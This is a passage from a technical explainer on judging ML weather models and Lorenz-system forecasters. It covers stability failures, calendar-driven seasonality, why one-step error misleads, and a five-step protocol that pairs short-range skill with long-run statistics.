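| Aurora, SFNO, DLESyM | none | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 126 | none |
| AIFS (from ECMWF) | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |

Pangu-Weather settles into a weather map that never changes, yet it passes two of the tests because a frozen map neither blows up nor has too much fine detail. Those tests detect only excess, so a test for too little variation is also needed.

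A realistic seasonal cycle also does not show that Aurora and AIFS have learned how January weather turns into June weather, because these models take the season from the calendar. When given the weather of 1 January together with a date in June, both moved to June conditions within days.

One-step error was again a poor guide to long-run performance. When the researchers removed certain internal shortcuts from small versions of Aurora and SFNO, one-step error rose by only about 11% and 5%, respectively. But the altered Aurora stopped reproducing the seasonal cycle in near-surface temperature after as little as 8 days, and the altered SFNO after 78.

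### Combining the scores

Short-range and long-run scores catch different faults, as the cases in this section show for a system like Lorenz's.

| Forecast | Error before the horizon | State distribution | Power spectrum | Largest exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at the mean | poor | poor | poor | poor |
| True record in random order | poor | perfect | poor | poor |
| True record run backwards | poor | perfect | perfect | poor |
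| Endless repeat of a past stretch | fair | fair | good | poor |
| New run of the true system from a random state | poor | good | good | good |
| Accurate model that later blows up | good | poor | poor | poor |

Only a model that does well in every column both tracks the system and behaves like it. An evaluation can cover them all in this order:

1. Estimate the horizon from λ, or from a measured curve of error growth, without using the model under test.
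2. Up to the horizon, score forecasts from many starting points by valid prediction time, or by CRPS if the forecaster provides an ensemble.
3. Beyond it, ignore point-by-point errors. Follow the skill of the ensemble against climatology until it is no longer distinguishable from zero, and score time averages separately if anyone needs them.
4. Run the model freely for hundreds of Lyapunov times or more, and compare its state distribution, power spectrum and largest exponent with those of a true record of the same length. Use the distance between two true records as the yardstick.
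5. If the system's conditions may change, repeat the long run under conditions that the training data did not include.

Short-term accuracy and long-run statistics are best reported side by side. Suppose model A of the Lorenz system has a median valid prediction time of 6.1 Lyapunov times, but in a free run of 1,000 Lyapunov times its fluid turns one way 70% of the time. Model B lasts 4.8 Lyapunov times, and its fluid turns that way 52% of the time. The standard error of these percentages is about 2 points, so A is clearly lopsided, while B may match the true value of 50%. A is the better choice for predicting the state 5 Lyapunov times ahead, and B is the better starting point for estimating how often the flow changes direction. A single combined score would depend on how much weight the judge gave each use.
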